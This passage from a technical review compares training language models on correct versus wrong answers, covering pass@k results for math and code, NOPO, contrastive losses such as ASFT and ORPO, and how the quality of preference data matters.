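Zhu and colleagues tested the negative term directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check. The model made eight attempts at each problem per round. In one run it learned only from its correct solutions, and in another only from its wrong ones.

Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at larger k, such as 256, also depends on how varied the attempts are. Training can therefore raise one and lower the other. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%.

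The table shows results on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and on two recent competitions:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
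| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training nearly matched PPO and GRPO with one attempt and lost no accuracy with 256. Positive-only training also raised accuracy with one attempt, but on MATH it did worse than the untrained model from four attempts onwards. The MATH results are the most reliable, because a single question changes the pass@256 score by 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 points on AMC.

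A second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage, and with it the model's pass@1 on MATH was 94.5%. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model without that stage, negative-only training reached 94.0% and GRPO 93.9%, while positive-only training made the model worse on MATH. Like Hamdan and Yuret's models, Qwen3-4B already had the ability, and learning from failures was enough to bring it out.

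### Why penalising failures kept the answers varied

Under negative-only training, the model's entropy stayed close to its original level. It fell quickly under positive-only training, and PPO and GRPO were in between. Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how each gradient shifts probability. Reinforcing one correct solution takes probability from the others, while penalizing an incorrect one raises the logits of the alternatives. Negative-only training also stops updating the model on problems where it no longer makes mistakes.

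This can be reconciled with the squeezing effect because a model's own mistakes are usually likely answers, which cause less squeezing. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model samples the second, which is wrong. The threshold S from the squeezing analysis is then 0.21 − 0.21 = 0, so the other three answers all gain probability. An answer with a probability of 1% would cause far more squeezing, but the model samples it only about once in a hundred attempts.

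The two losses also have the same gradient on any one problem, when averaged over every answer the model might sample. If C is the total probability of all correct answers, positive-only training maximises C and negative-only training minimises 1 − C, the total probability of all wrong answers, which is equivalent. The losses differ in which samples they use to estimate the gradient, and this matters most when C is close to 0 or 1.

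Suppose the model always solves a problem, using one of two correct solutions with equal probability. C is already 1, so the true gradient is zero. Positive-only training still reinforces whichever solution the model happened to sample, and one step of size 1 raises its probability from 50% to 73%. Repeated random steps tend to leave one solution rarely used. Negative-only training changes nothing because there are no mistakes to penalize. On a problem the model never solves, positive-only training does nothing, while negative-only training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely but provides no information about which answer is correct.

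Actual training differs from this calculation in dividing by answer length and updating several times on the same samples. But the calculation suggests that negative-only training should suit models that already solve most problems in at least some attempts. It is also consistent with an earlier finding by Xiong and colleagues, whose Reinforce runs improved most when they dropped problems that had only wrong answers.

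Zhu and colleagues found that even a strong model's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates of negative-only training. Keeping the correct solutions at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline.

### The same split on other models

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different mathematics dataset and three starting models. They compared the two one-sided runs with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that learns from both kinds of answer.

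| Starting model | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | Learned to guess answers without reasoning | Made no steady progress and began to write garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained on worked reasoning | Became worse | Became worse |

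Both teams found that positive-only training reduced entropy as a side effect, while negative-only training preserved it. Tang and colleagues also found that answers became shorter with positive-only training and longer with negative-only training. When they counted short word sequences in the models' solutions, the models with positive-only training repeated the most sequences from earlier correct solutions, and those with negative-only training produced the most new ones.

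Tang and colleagues disagree with Zhu and colleagues about whether negative-only training is enough. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model both teams used, Tang and colleagues found that it only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. It failed on the other two models. They suggest that Zhu and colleagues' result depended on an easy dataset and the use of few models. The length of training may also matter. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, each with several updates, which is probably beyond the point where Zhu and colleagues saw their negative-only runs decline.

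The garbled text is consistent with how penalties work when a model has no successes to learn from. Each penalty shifts probability to other tokens, and after enough penalties, some of it reaches tokens that make no sense. Positive-only training leads to guessing for a different reason. Checking the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful solution, and this training never penalises failed guesses.

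Both teams also found that when training uses both correct and wrong answers, it works better to give the wrong ones more weight. Zhu and colleagues gave them ten times as much. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that two to one worked best. They also ran the ten-to-one method on all three models, and its average over five benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's. These averages come from the checkpoint in each run that scored best on the same benchmarks, so they are probably somewhat too high.

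Some tokens within each answer mattered more than others. Tang and colleagues doubled the weight of the least likely fifth of tokens in correct answers and the most likely fifth in wrong ones, then let the extra weight fade over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO without the extra weight averaged 48.3% on three mathematics benchmarks. Adding weight to either group alone raised this to 50.8%, and adding it to both raised it to 53.2%, so the positive and negative signals contributed equally in this test. The likely tokens in wrong answers are also the ones that the unlikelihood loss pushes down hardest.

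### When only the failures are certain

These experiments relied on a program that could confirm correct answers, but often a check can only find errors. Code that fails a test is certainly wrong, but code that passes a few tests may still be wrong on other inputs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that among Qwen3-4B's solutions that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on CodeContests and 65% on TACO, two sets of programming problems.

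Their method, NOPO, never reinforces an answer that passed. It applies the NPO loss to the answers that failed, multiplied by the share of the model's 16 attempts that passed. If 4 of the 16 passed, each failed attempt gets a quarter of the usual weight, and if none passed, the problem has no effect. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. All training used only the public tests:

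| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@16 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Mostly wrong answers (Zhu and colleagues' mix) | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

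The pattern from mathematics is stronger on CodeContests. GRPO was best by a wide margin at one attempt, even though a fifth of its positive examples were wrong at the start. At 512 attempts it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, and NOPO solved many more. The best choice therefore depends on whether a user will take the first answer or can run and test hundreds.

The gains from training on failures also transferred better to new problems. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5% with 16 attempts per problem on three other coding datasets, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

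NOPO still makes some use of the answers that passed, because their number sets the weight on the failures. When Xu and colleagues removed this weight, results got worse on both the training benchmark and unseen ones. Training on failures also cannot help much if the check rarely finds them. For competition mathematics, the model had to look for errors in its own solutions, and Qwen3-8B caught only 9% of its wrong ones. Of the ten comparisons at 16 attempts, this was the only one in which GRPO did better than NOPO, and the difference was less than half a point.

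A similar problem may explain why studies disagree about filtering. Xiong and colleagues found that a model trained only on its correct mathematics solutions came within a point of GRPO. *Aletheia* (2026) compared the same two approaches on models that pick the best computer program from a set of candidates. GRPO beat filtering by about 12.6 points at every model size, and the smallest filtered model scored 32.3%, barely better than choosing at random. Many of the correct judgments that filtering keeps must therefore be lucky guesses with poor reasoning behind them. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

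### Linking the two terms or keeping them apart

The experiments described so far compare positive and negative signals, but they do not test what the contrastive term contributes by tying the two together. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests this contribution for eight losses, with the same data and the same tuning effort for each. Four of the losses depend mainly on the gap between the two responses, while the other four mainly score each response separately.

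The set includes the nearest thing to a direct test of unlikelihood training against DPO. The loss of ASFT, short for aligned supervised fine-tuning, is

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l),

where P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, as in ORPO. This is a likelihood loss on the chosen response plus an unlikelihood loss on the rejected one, although it applies to the average token, whereas Welleck and colleagues penalised specific bad tokens. ORPO's contrast uses the same P and can be written as

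−log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log(P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w)).

ASFT and ORPO therefore differ only in the last term, which makes the loss depend on how the two responses compare, not on their shared level.

Gorbatovski and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on example responses, then applied each loss without any further likelihood term. They also multiplied the log-odds in ASFT and ORPO by a constant β, as in DPO. The table shows win rates for summaries of Reddit posts by Llama 3.2 3B and for difficult requests to Llama 3.1 8B:

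| Loss | Scores responses | Summaries (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Together | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Together | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Together | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Together | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-zero | Separately | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Separately | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Mostly separately | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Separately | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On the summaries, only ASFT fell clearly behind. On Arena-Hard, every loss that scores the responses together beat every loss that scores them separately. If the eight methods were divided into two groups of four at random, this result would have a 1 in 70 chance. The same group came out ahead on Mistral 7B, but the 3-billion-parameter model showed no clear order on these harder requests. Each Arena-Hard score is uncertain by one to two points, so the exact ranking within each group means little.

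Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43 points, compared with 7 for ORPO. With β = 1, ASFT pushes only weakly against rejected responses that are already unlikely, as the ordinary unlikelihood loss does. When P_l falls from 0.3 to 0.01, the push on the response's log-odds shrinks to 3% of what it was, compared with 81% when β = 0.1. Much of the gap between plain unlikelihood training and DPO may therefore come from how quickly the push weakens, though a gap of several points remained on Arena-Hard after tuning.

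Gorbatovski and colleagues think that separate losses waste model capacity on each prompt's overall level. Such a loss keeps raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one even when the model already ranks them correctly. A contrastive loss has much less effect on a pair once it is ranked correctly, which leaves the model more capacity for difficult pairs. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity either way, and on very hard ones it learns too little for the difference to show. This would explain why the gap appears only at medium difficulty, but the evidence comes from toy experiments and statistical patterns in real data. If the explanation is right, contrastive losses work well partly because they ignore absolute likelihoods, which is also what makes displacement possible.

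The experiments also suggest that the positive term can be more useful in a separate stage before contrastive training than as part of the contrastive stage. Llama 3.1 8B won 24.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when it was fine-tuned first and then trained with ORPO's contrastive term alone. It won 13.4% when the second stage also included ORPO's usual likelihood term. These results apply to fixed preference pairs, since Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test responses that the model writes during training.

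### How likely the good answers were to begin with

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) tested when it helps to lower the probability of worse responses. In their simplest experiment, each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and a known formula gave its reward. The starting model rarely wrote the best responses in one version of the experiment and often wrote them in the other.

When the best responses were rare, IPO clearly beat two methods that only raise the likelihood of good responses. Adding a term that lowers the likelihood of bad responses, in the style of unlikelihood training, brought one of those methods close to IPO. When the best responses were already common, the gap was smaller. In an even simpler version with one-token responses, imitating the best samples beat IPO.

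The same pattern appeared in language models trained to write responses of a certain length. DPO did much better than fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the goal was to write as little as possible, but the two did equally well when the goal was the average length in the data, which the model already tended to produce. Training on fresh samples from the model helped under the same conditions as lowering the probability of rejected responses, and combining the two helped most. When the target was far from what the model usually wrote, DPO on fresh samples did better than either reinforcement learning or DPO on fixed data.

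This finding is consistent with the results from mathematics, where negative-only training worked best on models that already knew the answers, because the two findings concern different comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues' contrastive methods also used chosen responses, which gave the model good answers to move toward. Negative-only training has no such examples, so it relies on the model's other likely answers being good. A model that seldom writes good answers may therefore gain a lot from training that lowers the probability of bad answers if it also includes good examples, but little if it doesn't.

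They also reach a different conclusion about variety. In their analysis, pushing down bad responses concentrates the freed probability on the most likely alternatives, while imitation encourages the model to cover every good response in the data. Zhu and colleagues found more variety after negative-only training. The findings probably differ because the positive signal came from different data. Training on a fixed set of good responses keeps reinforcing all of them, but a model that imitates its own successes trains on fewer kinds of successful response each round.

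How often the model succeeds also determines which individual answers are informative. *Beyond Variance* (2026) describes the emphasis on negative examples as dependent on the setting, and trains on just two problems, a hard one with rare successes and an easy one with rare failures. GRPO already gives rarer outcomes larger weights. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the single wrong answer gets −2.65. The positive signal therefore provides most of the information on hard problems and the negative signal on easy ones, and an average over a dataset depends on how many hard and easy problems it contains.

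### How good the chosen answers are

In ordinary preference data, no program can check the responses, and the quality of the chosen ones varies widely. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether this matters more than the choice of loss. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise news articles in two ways. One used human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. The other used news summaries by a larger model as chosen responses and the dataset's original summaries as rejected ones. An AI judge compared the results with the original summaries:

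| Method | Reddit preferences (%) | Larger model's news summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the good responses | 36.1 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 38.3 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 35.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 58.8 | 80.2 |

Changing the data raised every method's score by 21 to 47 points. With the larger model's summaries, the methods scored within five points of each other, and fine-tuning on the good responses alone did best. The second dataset also matched the topic of the test, so the datasets differed in more than quality, and an AI judge may favour another AI's style. On OLMo 3 7B, DPO on the same kind of pairs did slightly better than fine-tuning (72.3% against 70.5%).

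The opposite happened on Geng and colleagues' filtered version of UltraFeedback, where imitation did harm and DPO helped a little. A rejected response adds most when the chosen one is only somewhat better than what the model would write anyway, because the comparison then contains information that the chosen response alone does not. When a much stronger model has written the chosen response, copying it can capture most of the benefit. But in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the larger model's summaries produced a narrower range of outputs.
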